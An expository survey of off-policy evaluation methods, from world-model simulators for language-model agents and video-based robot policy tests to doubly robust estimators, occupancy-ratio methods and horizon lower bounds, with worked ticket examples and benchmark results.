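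A neural network compresses each observation, such as a web page, into a vector of 64 numbers. A small adapter converts the vector into input for the agent's language model. The agent then writes an action, and the diffusion model generates the vector for the next observation. Other parts of the system predict the score and whether the task has ended. The estimate is the average over 32 or 64 simulated episodes of at most 30 steps. The simulator is trained only on the log. Evaluating a new agent requires fitting a new adapter, but not collecting new trajectories or retraining the simulator.

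In generating the next observation o′ from the history h and the action a, ADWM combines three factors:

p(o′ | h, a) ∝ p(o′ | h) · p(a | o′, h)^ω · C(o′)^η.

The first factor keeps the observation similar to those in the log. The second makes it consistent with the action just taken. The third, C, favors observations after which the agent's own later actions would be probable. The exponents ω and η set the strength of the last two factors.

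The third factor, C, is hard to justify. A real environment's response depends on the history and the action, not on which agent acts next. If C used proper importance ratios, it would always equal 1, for the same reason that per-decision importance sampling can drop later ratios. ADWM does not divide by the logging policy's probabilities, which the researchers treat as unknown. They claim in an appendix that the simulated trajectories would still match the agent's real ones if the learned model were perfect, but their proof drops the logging policy's probabilities between one line and the next. The claim holds only in special cases, such as when the logging policy gives equal probability to every sequence of actions that the agent might take. C may still be a useful heuristic, since removing it lowered the rank correlation on WebShop, the simulated online store, from 0.90 to 0.30.

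The researchers tested ADWM on WebShop, HotpotQA (answering questions by searching), ScienceWorld (text-based science experiments) and ALFWorld (text-based household tasks). They used six configurations, and in each one the log did not include the agent under evaluation. Five configurations had one agent each, in five versions that took a random action 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the time. The sixth pooled the versions of two agents, making ten in that configuration. The researchers ran each version in the real benchmark for 64 to 128 episodes and compared the true ranking with each method's predicted ranking.

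| Method | Mean rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWM | +0.82 | +0.67 | +0.90 |
| Self-normalized importance sampling | +0.48 | 0.00 | +0.97 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | +0.10 | −0.21 | +0.82 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 | 0.00 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 | +0.40 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 | +0.21 |

ADWM was the only method with a positive correlation in every configuration, but the comparison favored it because two of its competitors never used the agent's own actions. The direct method predicted a value from the situation alone, so it gave all five versions of an agent the same score. Fitted Q evaluation assumed that the agent would take whichever action had the highest predicted value, because computing the agent's probability for every possible action was impractical. The researchers attribute the good scores of self-normalized importance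 sampling to a numerical artifact, in which weights were so small that the computer rounded them to zero.

The test was also easy to pass without knowing anything about the agents, because acting more randomly nearly always made an agent worse. Judging by the published scores, ranking the five versions by their share of random actions, without any model, would give an average correlation of about 0.95 across the five single-agent configurations, compared with 0.82 for ADWM. Liu and colleagues noticed this problem in fitted Q evaluation, whose standard version produces values that fall automatically as randomness rises. It scored about 0.9 everywhere until the researchers removed that feature. A more demanding test would compare different agents of similar quality, but Liu and colleagues explain that few published agents come in several strengths on the same benchmark.

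The results are also imprecise because there are only five versions to rank. The 95 percent interval for the correlation in one ALFWorld configuration runs from −0.91 to +1.00. In another configuration, the correlation was −0.50 with one random seed and +1.00 with another. The headline figures average the predictions over five seeds before ranking them, which hides much of this variation.

The predicted values themselves are far from the real ones, as two of the configurations show:

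| Share of random actions | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, real score | 0.165 | 0.151 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.065 |
| HotpotQA, predicted | 0.508 | 0.496 | 0.454 | 0.418 | 0.364 |
| ALFWorld, real score | 0.250 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| ALFWorld, predicted | 0.792 | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.767 | 0.778 |

In ALFWorld, the version that acted entirely at random failed all 72 real episodes, yet its predicted success rate was 78 percent. The training procedure probably explains part of this gap. Successes were rare in the log, so the researchers repeated each successful trajectory five times, and in ALFWorld they also gave successes extra weight when training the score predictor. Both steps help a model learn to recognize success, but they also make success seem more common than it is. The researchers claim only to rank agents, and an overseer can't determine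 from a ranking whether even the best agent is good enough to run.

It is also hard to know when to trust such a simulator. Liu and colleagues compared training checkpoints and found no consistent relationship between a checkpoint's prediction error on held-out data and how accurately it evaluated agents. Finding out which checkpoint evaluates agents well therefore requires executing some actions for real.

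### Testing robots inside a video model

The models above learn only from the log. A video model trained on large amounts of general footage can also use what it learned there about how objects look and move. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind used this idea to test policies for a two-armed robot. The researchers further trained Veo 2, the company's video generator, on robot recordings. Given the current camera images and the robot's planned movements, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would show next, and the policy responds to those images.

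The team compared eight versions of a policy on five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. Across the whole project, the team checked the predictions against more than 1,600 real trials. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were always too low. ADWM's predictions were too high, so there is no general rule for correcting a simulator's values without real trials.

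The researchers then tested conditions that the policies had not met in training. They used an image editor to change the tablecloth, add a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or replace the object that the robot had to handle. They also set up matching scenes in the real world. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least and the new objects the most. The predicted and real success rates had a linear correlation of 0.86, but across only a handful of conditions. The videos also helped explain failures, such as when the robot was told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush and reached for a familiar banana instead. Comparing different policies on new objects was harder because all of them did badly.

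The safety tests come closest to the overseer's problem, because they concern actions that nobody would want to try for real. The team generated scenes containing a hazard and kept those where the danger depended on what the robot did, not just on the instruction. In one, the simulated robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. When the team recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

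These are selected examples, and the paper gives no rate of false alarms or missed dangers. An overseer would need the rate of missed dangers before approving an action because its simulation showed no danger. The simulator also has trouble with contact between objects, especially small ones, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Such an error could add a false hazard to the simulation or hide a real one. The team considers keeping a simulation consistent for a minute or more an unsolved problem.

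Human judges are another bottleneck. In *WorldGym*, Yang replaces them with a vision-language model that scores the generated videos, and reports a high correlation between simulated and real success rates. This saves labor but adds another source of error, since the scorer can misread a video even when the video is accurate.

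## Doubly robust estimators and how the methods compare

The faulty outcome model for the tickets predicts a success rate of 0.7 for B, but 90 of the 100 B tickets in the log succeeded. A doubly robust estimator starts with the direct method's estimate and uses such prediction errors to correct it. It multiplies each error by the importance weight, so an error counts for more when the target policy would take that action often.

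### Correcting a prediction with logged errors

For single decisions, the estimator is

V̂_DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | Xᵢ)·q̂(Xᵢ, a) + wᵢ·(Yᵢ − q̂(Xᵢ, Aᵢ)) ].

The first term in the brackets is the direct method, which gives 0.72 for the tickets. The second is the correction. The model predicts 70 successes among the B tickets and there were 90, so with a weight of 8 the correction is

8 × (90 − 70) / 1,000 = 0.16.

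The model predicts 720 successes among the A tickets, which is exactly right, so they add nothing. The estimate returns to 0.88.

*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) brought this estimator to policy evaluation from statistics, where a version for regression dates from 1976. The doubly robust estimator reduces to importance sampling if the model predicts zero everywhere, and to the baseline correction V̂_β if the model predicts a constant β.

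### Why one correct part is enough

Suppose the analyst has fitted propensities μ̂, which may be wrong, and an outcome model q̂, which may also be wrong. For a record with situation X, averaging over the action that μ takes and the outcome that follows gives

Σₐ π(a | X)·q̂(X, a) + Σₐ μ(a | X)·(π(a | X) / μ̂(a | X))·(q(X, a) − q̂(X, a)).

Subtracting the correct answer, Σₐ π(a | X)·q(X, a), and averaging over situations leaves the bias:

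E[ Σₐ π(a | X)·(q̂(X, a) − q(X, a))·(1 − μ(a | X)/μ̂(a | X)) ].

The first difference is zero if the outcome model is right, and the second is zero if the propensities are right. Either is enough to make the estimator unbiased, which is why it is called doubly robust. When the company has stored the true propensities, it can use any outcome model, however poor, without introducing bias.

The formula also helps when both parts are slightly wrong, because it multiplies their errors. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 for B instead of 0.9, and the fitted propensity of B is 0.11 instead of 0.10. On average, the direct method's estimate is then 8 percentage points too low and the importance sampling estimate is about 6 points too low, but the doubly robust estimate is less than one point too low.

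The correction also reduces variance. With the true propensities, the standard error for the tickets is 2.9 points, compared with 7.1 for plain importance sampling, even though the model's prediction for B is off by 0.2. A perfect model would reduce it only to 2.4. The remaining error comes from chance variation in the outcomes, which no model can predict and which the weights still multiply.

Dudík and colleagues tested the doubly robust estimator on nine classification datasets, treating labels as actions. They revealed the score of only one randomly chosen label per example. Over 500 repetitions, they compared each method's estimate of a classifier's error rate with the true rate. Importance sampling and the doubly robust estimator were both unbiased because the propensities were known, and the doubly robust estimator had lower variance. The direct method was much more biased because its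 linear model fitted the outcomes badly.

### What the name does not promise

Double robustness protects against one wrong part, not two. Take a target policy that always chooses an action with a true success rate of 0.1. The model predicts 0.4, and the fitted propensity is 0.04 when the true one is 0.10. On average, the direct method gives 0.40 and importance sampling gives 0.25. The doubly robust estimator gives

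0.4 + (0.10/0.04) × (0.1 − 0.4) = −0.35,

which is further from the truth than either, and is not even a possible success rate. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, saw poor propensity estimates push doubly robust methods below simple direct ones, especially with little data. They note that Kang and Schafer had described a similar problem in statistics in 2007.

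A doubly robust estimate can be inaccurate even when the propensities are correct. Its variance includes the squared model error multiplied by roughly 1/μ, where μ is the propensity, so a modest prediction error can add a lot of variance when the propensity is small. The direct method has no such term. It may be more biased, but it can still be more accurate when the log is small and the weights are large.

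### Cross-fitting

The proof above assumes that q̂ is fixed before the records used for the correction are examined. If the analyst fits the model to those same records, the proof no longer holds. For example, a model flexible enough to memorize the outcome of every logged ticket has zero error on those tickets. The correction is then zero, and the estimate equals the direct method's, however badly the model predicts the outcomes of actions nobody logged.

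One remedy is to fit the model on half the log and compute the estimate on the other half, but this wastes data. Cross-fitting uses all of it:

1. Divide the log into k parts.
2. For each part, fit the outcome model on the other k − 1 parts and compute the doubly robust terms for the records in the part left out.
3. Average the terms over the whole log.

Each record's prediction then comes from a model that was not trained on it. If the analyst also has to estimate the propensities, those estimates use the same division of the data.

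Jain, Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction*, show that a doubly robust estimate that reuses its training data can stay wrong even with unlimited data, after its model has been trained for a single step of gradient descent. This can happen when the number of features describing each situation grows in proportion to the number of records. Cross-fitting avoids the problem, but each model trains on fewer records and may predict worse. They propose correcting for each record's influence on its own prediction, which would let analysts use the full log for both training and estimation. Their guarantees assume normally distributed features and a logging policy whose choices don't depend on the situation, so cross-fitting remains the more general solution.

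### Sequences of actions

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the estimator to sequences by treating each step as a single decision whose outcome includes everything that comes later. Let Q̂ be an estimate of Q^π, for instance from fitted Q evaluation, and let v̂(x) = Σₐ π(a | x)·Q̂(x, a). Starting from the end of a trajectory, with V̂_{T+1} = 0, compute

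V̂ₜ = v̂(xₜ) + (π(aₜ | xₜ)/μ(aₜ | xₜ))·( yₜ + γ·V̂ₜ₊₁ − Q̂(xₜ, aₜ) ).

The estimate is the average of V̂₁ over the trajectories. With known propensities and a model fitted on separate data, it is unbiased. Written out in full, it is

V̂₁ = v̂(x₁) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹·w₁:t·( yₜ + γ·v̂(xₜ₊₁) − Q̂(xₜ, aₜ) ),

so the products of ratios from importance sampling are still there, but they multiply prediction errors instead of outcomes.

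Suppose a ticket takes two choices and is scored only at the end, without discounting, and the model predicts 0.7 after B and 0.8 after A at both steps. The agent chose B twice and succeeded. The last step gives 0.72 + 8 × (1 − 0.7) = 3.12, and the first gives 0.72 + 8 × (3.12 − 0.7) = 20.08. Importance sampling would score this trajectory 64. Using the model removes two thirds of the excess, but this one trajectory still contributes 20 to an average that should be below 1.

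Jiang and Li prove that even a perfect Q̂ removes only the variance due to which actions μ happened to take. The variance from the environment's own randomness remains, multiplied by the squared weights. When the situation at each step is the full history, no unbiased estimator can have lower variance than their estimator with a perfect Q̂, unless it has extra knowledge about the environment.

One test used Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, with 100 steps per trajectory and logged actions chosen at random. When the data was suitably split between fitting the model and computing the correction, the doubly robust estimator beat both plain and self-normalized importance sampling for all four target policies. Even with a constant guess in place of the model, it beat them most of the time. In a sailing task, self-normalized importance sampling did as well as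 the doubly robust estimator for two of the four policies.

### Blending the model and the weights

In *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas and Brunskill (2016) proposed two changes. One, the weighted doubly robust estimator, combines the recursive estimator with self-normalization. At each step t, it divides a trajectory's weight w₁:t by the sum of all trajectories' weights at that step, instead of by n. As with single decisions, the lower variance usually outweighs the added bias.

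In their simulations, the weighted version always had lower mean squared error than the other estimators that used full importance weights, sometimes by a factor of more than ten. The learned environment model alone was more accurate when it could represent the environment correctly, because the correction then only added noise. When it could not, its error stopped shrinking as data accumulated, while the weighted estimator kept improving.

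MAGIC (model and guided importance sampling combining) is their attempt to get the better of the two without knowing which case applies. For a range of cut-off points j, it uses the weighted doubly robust estimator for the steps up to j and the model's predictions for the steps after it. The earliest cut-off relies entirely on the model and the latest entirely on the weighted estimator. MAGIC then averages these estimates, with shares c that are non-negative, sum to 1, and minimize

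cᵀ(Ω̂ + b̂b̂ᵀ)c,

where Ω̂ holds the estimated variances and covariances of the candidates and b̂ their estimated biases. This is the bias-variance formula for mean squared error, applied to the average.

MAGIC can compute Ω̂ from the log, but the biases depend on the unknown true value. It therefore builds a confidence interval around the weighted doubly robust estimate and uses each candidate's distance from that interval as its estimated bias. Suppose the interval runs from 0.70 to 1.00 and the model's estimate is 0.72. The estimate lies inside the interval, so its estimated bias is zero and the low-variance model gets a large weight. If more data narrows the interval to 0.84–0.92, the estimated bias rises to 0.12 and the model loses most of that weight.

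Thomas and Brunskill found that MAGIC generally matched or beat the better of the two methods it combines, though it fell slightly short of the model where the model was accurate. It did best on a task where important information was missing early in each trajectory but not later. On that task, it could use the weights for the early steps and the model for the rest.

### The comparative benchmarks

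Papers that introduce an estimator tend to test it where it should do well. On a small grid task with 250 records for evaluation, *Intrinsically Efficient, Stable, and Bounded Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports a root mean squared error of 2.9 for the direct method, 0.64 for per-decision importance sampling and 0.17 for the doubly robust estimator. These conditions favored the doubly robust estimator because the outcome model was poor and the two policies were similar enough to keep the weights moderate.

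Voloshin and colleagues ran the first broad comparison, which became the Caltech OPE Benchmarking Suite (COBS). It's several years old and doesn't cover the newer generative simulators, but its design is still instructive. They compared 33 methods in eight environments, from small graphs to the Atari racing game Enduro, varying the horizon, the amount of data, the randomness of the environment and how much the target policy differed from the policy that produced the data. They ran the target policy 10,000 times to find its true value and repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. The table shows how often each recommended method came within 10 percent of the best one.

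| Method | Near the top | Conditions that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC with fitted Q evaluation | 30.0% | Badly misspecified model |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 23.7% | Random environment, very different policies |
| Occupancy weighting | 19.0% | Long horizon, similar policies |
| MAGIC with multi-step Q evaluation | 17.3% | Badly misspecified model, ample computing power |
| Multi-step Q evaluation | 15.0% | Moderately different policies, ample computing power |
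| Self-normalized per-decision importance sampling | 4.7% | Short horizon, similar policies |

Even the most reliable method was far from the best in most experiments. Doubly robust methods, including MAGIC, clearly performed best when the researchers hid part of the situation from the model, and they improved consistently when data was plentiful. Direct methods often performed best when data was scarce, the environment was random, or the propensities had to be estimated. These conditions are common, so it was not safe to assume, as people often do, that doubly robust methods beat direct ones.

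Differences between the policies also mattered more than many researchers had assumed. Voloshin and colleagues started from an easy case and made it harder in two ways, each of which raised the largest possible importance weight by the same amount. Lengthening the horizon multiplied the error by about 10, while making the policies more different multiplied it by about 100. On Enduro, which had 1,000 steps, no direct method convincingly beat averaging the logged outcomes, which ignores the target policy.

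Learned environment models were among the worst direct methods in COBS, particularly with image inputs. Self-normalized per-decision importance sampling was usually the best of the pure weighting methods, but it did fairly poorly in the randomly generated environments that Precup and colleagues used.

*Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) introduced DOPE, a second standard benchmark, with larger datasets and harder control tasks. Its policies come from successive stages of training, so they differ in ability. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DOPE's six baseline methods, which include fitted Q evaluation, importance sampling, a learned environment model and a doubly robust estimator. DOPE's most lasting contribution may be its three measures, which later papers such as *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) adopted. They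 are absolute error, rank correlation and regret@1, which is how much worse the policy with the highest estimate is than the best policy. An estimator that rates every policy 30 points too high has a perfect rank correlation and zero regret, but an absolute error of 30 points.

Both benchmarks rely on simulators. *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (2020) tests estimators on real decisions, using logs from two policies that both ran. The analyst estimates one policy's value from the other's log, then compares the estimate with the average outcome in the first policy's own log.

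More recent comparisons cover narrower problems. *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (Iguchi and Kishimoto, 2026) simulated users who browse ranked lists in different ways, and measured the effect of adding an outcome model to a weighting method designed for this problem. For lists of eight items, adding the model cut the mean squared error from 3.27 to 2.47 with 1,000 records and from 1.36 to 0.11 with 32,000. At the smallest sample size, it slightly raised the variance but reduced the bias by much more. The improvement shrank from 91 percent for lists of four items to 37 percent for lists of 14. The data are synthetic and cover one kind of decision, so these findings don't overturn the mixed results in COBS. Results were also mixed in tests on AI agents' tool calls, where direct regression beat the doubly robust estimator in one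 setting and lost to it in another.

### Choosing an estimator without the answer

Analysts can't choose between off-policy estimators by testing them on held-out records, as they can with ordinary prediction models, because the correct answer is the value of a policy that never ran. Voloshin and colleagues offer a decision tree based on how long the horizon is, how different the policies are, and whether the model is misspecified. They acknowledge that analysts often can't determine these things, and call a systematic selection method an important missing piece.

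MAGIC only partly solves this problem because it replaces the unknown value with a confidence interval from one of the estimators it is comparing, so its choice depends on that interval's accuracy. If confounding has biased the weighted estimate, or the log never includes an action that matters, MAGIC will measure the model's bias against an inaccurate interval.

Choosing an *outcome model* is easier. Jain and colleagues use a standard criterion, the prediction error weighted towards the target policy's actions, E_μ[ w·(Y − q̂(X, A))² ]. Chance in the outcomes adds the same amount to every model's score, so the model with the lowest score also has the lowest weighted error relative to the true averages. For the tickets, the ordinary prediction error was almost the same for the faulty model (0.157) as for a perfect one (0.153). The weighted errors are 0.136 and 0.104, a difference eight times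 as large. But large weights make the score noisy, and the best predictor doesn't always give the most accurate estimate of the policy's value. Cross-validation can also pick the wrong model, because the ranking of the candidates may change once the analyst refits them on the full log.

A company that has already run several policies can apply the Open Bandit check to its own history and keep the estimator that would have best predicted the known results. This works if the next policy differs from the logging policy about as much as the earlier ones did. In COBS, the best method changed with the size of this difference, so the chosen estimator may not suit an agent that differs much more from the logging policy than its predecessors did.

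Analysts often compute several estimates. Alves and colleagues rank policies with a doubly robust estimator, fit its models on separate data, and use plain and self-normalized importance sampling as checks. A large disagreement is a warning that the weights are too noisy or the outcome model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because all three come from the same log and would share any error caused by information missing from it.

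## What long sequences of actions do to the estimates

Doubly robust estimators shrink the quantities that the importance weights multiply, but each weight is still a product with one factor per action. The size of these products depends on the length of the task and how much the two policies differ.

### How fast the weights spread

In the ticket log, the squared weights average 6.44. Suppose a task takes T choices, each with the same probabilities whatever came before. The ratios are then independent, so the average of their squared product is the product of their average squares:

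E_μ[w₁:T²] = 6.44ᵀ.

The mean squared weight over T steps is 6.44ᵀ, which is about 11,000 after five steps and 120 million after ten. The weights still average 1, so nearly all of the mean square is variance. The effective sample size for n tasks is roughly n/6.44ᵀ, so 1,000 three-step tasks have an effective sample size of about four.

The log contains almost no tasks like those the bolder agent would produce. Over ten steps, that agent would choose B at least seven times on 88 percent of tasks, while the logging agent did so on about one task in 110,000. With 1,000 logged tasks, the plain estimate of the success rate would be below 0.1 in more than four logs out of five and above 20 in about one in a hundred. It is unbiased only because the rare huge errors balance the common small ones. Per-decision weighting helps with outcomes that arrive early, but not with a score at the end.

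Smaller differences also compound. If the logging policy chooses each of two actions half the time and the target policy chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the average squared weight is 1.04 per step. After 100 steps it is about 50.

The same calculation shows how close the two policies must be. The effective sample size stays at or above a tenth of the log only if the average squared weight per step is at most 10^(1/T). The table gives the highest probability the target policy can then assign to one of two actions at every step.

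| Steps | Largest average squared weight per step | If the log has 0.5 | If the log has 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.023 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 1.0023 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

The permitted gap between the policies is inversely proportional to the square root of the horizon, so a task 100 times as long needs policies about ten times as close. But only the steps where the policies differ affect the weights. If a new version of an agent behaves exactly like the old one except at two steps out of 100, then 98 of the 100 factors in each weight equal 1.

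Separately trained language-model agents differ from each other far more than this. In the ADWM tests, Liu and colleagues measured trajectory likelihood ratios that spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

### Weighting situations instead of histories

A trajectory weight reflects every choice leading to a situation, including choices that no longer matter. Suppose the agent's own fix (B) always leaves a customer's server patched, while a human (A) patches it half the time. Of the 1,000 logged tickets, 550 reach the patched state, 450 through A and 100 through B. The bolder agent would bring 900 tickets to that state, 100 through A and 800 through B.

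If later events depend only on whether the server is patched, and not on who patched it, the 550 tickets are interchangeable. Together they represent 900 tickets, so each gets a weight of 900/550 = 1.64. Trajectory weighting gives 450 of them a weight of 0.222 and the other 100 a weight of 8. The average weight is the same, but the average squared weight is 11.7 instead of 2.7.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) builds an estimator on this idea and shows that the new weight is the average of the trajectory weights over all histories that lead to the same situation and action. The more histories lead there, the more of the spread this averaging can remove.

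To write it in general, let d_π(x, a) be the discounted share of its time that the target policy π spends taking action a in situation x:

d_π(x, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · Pr_π(xₜ = x, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Let d_log(x, a) be the corresponding share of the logged steps. The occupancy ratio is

ω(x, a) = d_π(x, a) / d_log(x, a),

and the value of the target policy follows from single steps:

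(1 − γ)·V(π) = E_log[ ω(x, a)·y ].

The formula contains no product over time. Liu, Tang and colleagues calculate the difference this makes exactly for an agent that moves around a circle with an odd number of positions. The logging policy steps clockwise with probability p and the target policy with probability 1 − p. By symmetry, both policies spend equal time at every position in the long run, so the occupancy ratio equals the ratio of their probabilities for the current action. With p = 0.6, the average square of this ratio is 1.17 whatever the horizon. The average square of the trajectory weight is 1.17ᵀ after T steps, or about 5 million after 100 steps. They also prove that self-normalizing the trajectory weights doesn't remove the exponential growth.

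### Finding the ratio without running the policy

Counting gives d_log, but nobody has run π, so d_π has to come from an equation. The time that π spends in a situation must equal the time that flows into it, either from the start of a task or from an earlier step:

d_π(x′) = (1 − γ)·p₁(x′) + γ Σₓ,ₐ d_π(x, a)·P(x′ | x, a),

where p₁ is the distribution of starting situations, P describes how the environment responds, and d_π(x, a) = d_π(x)·π(a | x). This step relies on the Markov property: the next situation depends only on the current situation and action.

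The analyst doesn't know P, but every logged step is a sample from it. Multiplying the flow equation by a test function f and adding up gives a condition that the log can check:

E_log[ ω(x, a)·( f(x, a) − γ f(x′, a′) ) ] = (1 − γ)·E[ f(x₁, a₁) ],

with a′ and a₁ drawn from π. The true ratio satisfies this for every f, while a wrong ratio violates it for some f.

Liu, Tang and colleagues therefore fit two functions against each other. One estimates the ratio, and the other, the critic, is the f with the largest violation for that estimate. If the critic's class contains the target policy's value function, that largest violation limits the error of the value estimate. They tested the method on a taxi simulation with 2,000 situations, a pendulum and a traffic simulator. In the taxi task, it was almost as accurate as running the target policy. It improved as the trajectories grew longer, while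 the usual importance sampling estimators got worse.

Their method requires a single known logging policy that chooses from the current situation alone. Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, removed that requirement, so the log can come from several unknown policies. (DICE stands for distribution correction estimation.) The derivation starts from the fact that ½mz² − nz is smallest at z = n/m. Choosing a value z(x, a) for every situation and action to minimize

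½·E_log[z²] − E_π[z]

therefore gives z = d_π/d_log = ω. Here E_π averages over the steps that π would take, which the log doesn't contain. Now write z as the difference between a function ν at one step and its discounted average at the next, z(x, a) = ν(x, a) − γ·E[ν(x′, a′)]. When the second term is added up over time, each step's subtraction cancels the next step's term, and only the start remains. The problem becomes minimizing

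½·E_log[ ( ν(x, a) − γ·E[ν(x′, a′)] )² ] − (1 − γ)·E[ν(x₁, a₁)],

which needs only logged steps, starting situations and actions drawn from π. The ratio is the difference inside the large brackets at the minimum. Because that difference contains an average over next situations and the log usually shows only one, DualDICE also fits a second function, which converges to the ratio itself.

Nachum and colleagues assume that the log covers everything π would reach and that the ratio is bounded. In the taxi task, where they could solve the equations exactly, DualDICE and an earlier ratio method did about equally well. With neural networks on two control tasks, DualDICE remained accurate, but the earlier method was too unstable to learn anything on the harder one. Fitting the ratio is still unreliable. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026)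 uses DualDICE as a baseline and reports some negative estimates of the ratio, although a ratio of two shares of time can't be negative.

### Fitting the ratio without a critic

The contest between ratio and critic works only if the critic can detect the errors of every candidate ratio. The usual guarantee needs a completeness condition, much like the Bellman completeness that fitted Q evaluation needs. van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, remove this condition with a method called FORE, which has no critic. It starts with a ratio of 1 everywhere and repeats two operations:

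1. Using the current ratio, weight the logged steps and move each one forward, from (x, a) to (x′, a′), with a′ drawn from π. Mix the result with starting situations in the proportions γ and 1 − γ.
2. Fit a new positive ratio that makes the log resemble this mixture as closely as possible, and scale it to average 1 over the log.

Resemblance here means low relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With unlimited data, the first operation multiplies the relative entropy to the true ratio by at most γ. The second can't undo this reduction if the class of log-ratios is convex and contains the true one. Fitted Q evaluation lacks this guarantee because its update and its regression use different measures of distance, so one can undo the other's progress.

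FORE therefore needs a class that contains the true ratio, but the class doesn't have to contain every intermediate result. FORE still needs coverage, and its full theory also requires the ratio to be positive throughout the log and the class of ratios to be bounded. When the log lacks coverage, a variant counts only the outcomes before π first reaches an unlogged situation or action.

Van der Laan and Kallus tested FORE on a small example designed to make fitted Q evaluation diverge. Ordinary fitted Q evaluation multiplied its error by 2.1 per round. Weighting its regressions by the FORE ratio lowered that factor to 0.80. A second example with 10,000 logged steps gave these root mean squared errors:

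| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q evaluation | 41,800 |
| DualDICE | 0.543 |
| FORE | 0.428 |
| Minimax weight learning | 0.319 |
| Fitted Q evaluation weighted by FORE | 0.052 |
| Minimax Q learning | 0.025 |

Minimax weight learning fits a ratio and minimax Q learning fits a value function, and both use a critic. FORE estimated the ratio most accurately, but both minimax methods gave better value estimates than FORE alone. The researchers had tuned the critics favorably, which an analyst who didn't know the true answer couldn't do.

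### Double reinforcement learning

An occupancy ratio can also replace the trajectory weight in a doubly robust estimator. Kallus and Uehara (2019), in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, do this with a separate ratio ωₜ for each step t:

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ v̂(x₁) + Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹·ω̂ₜ(xₜ, aₜ)·( yₜ + γ·v̂(xₜ₊₁) − Q̂(xₜ, aₜ) ) ].

This is Jiang and Li's estimator with ω̂ₜ in place of w₁:t. It uses cross-fitting to estimate both the ratios and the value functions. The estimate is still doubly robust, and when the ratios and value functions are both accurate enough, it has the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in a large log.

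Kallus and Uehara derive this minimum for two cases. It contains squared trajectory weights if the future may depend on the entire history, but squared occupancy ratios, which are usually much smaller, if the environment is Markov. An estimator that multiplies action ratios in a Markov environment therefore wastes information, even if it's doubly robust.

The waste is greater when the environment follows the same rules at every step. *Efficiently Breaking the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019), their follow-up paper, studies logs whose trajectories may be few but are very long. Every step is evidence about the same rules, so longer trajectories can make up for having few of them. Many standard importance sampling and doubly robust estimators don't use this fact, so their errors shrink more slowly as the data grows. The paper's estimator reaches the best possible rate, provided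 the ratio and the value function can be estimated well.

### When no situation recurs

All of these gains come from histories that meet. Jiang and Li's lower bound covers the opposite case, in which they never do. It assumes that the situation at each step is the complete history, that observations and actions come from finite sets, and that nothing is known about how the outcomes of one history relate to those of another. Under these assumptions, even the best unbiased estimator has a variance that includes

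(1/n)·E_μ[ w₁:T² · Var(Y | history) ],

when the only score comes at the end.

Suppose every sequence of choices by the ticket agent would succeed 90 percent of the time, but the analyst doesn't know this. The variance of a single outcome is 0.09, so the bound is 6.44ᵀ × 0.09/n. To get a standard error of 5 percentage points, an unbiased estimator needs about 400,000 trajectories for five steps and more than four billion for ten. The logged average would be far more accurate, but only because every sequence has the same success rate. An analyst who uses it for that reason is assuming that the rates are equal, and the estimate is biased if that assumption is wrong.

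Accepting bias does not solve the problem in general either. Liu, Tang and colleagues cite proofs that, in the worst case, any estimator's mean squared error must depend exponentially on the horizon.

### When a simple value function is not enough

One might hope to avoid the problem by assuming that similar histories have similar values. The most convenient version of this assumption is linear: the value of each situation and action is a weighted sum of d known features. Wang, Foster and Kakade showed in 2020 that this is not enough. They made two assumptions that seem generous:

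- *Realizability.* The linear form is exactly right at every step, for every policy.
- *Feature coverage.* The logged features are spread as evenly over all d directions as possible.

Even so, in some environments any method needs on the order of (d/2)ᵀ records to estimate a policy's value to within a fixed error. This result doesn't assume Bellman completeness or that the log contains every situation the target policy reaches.

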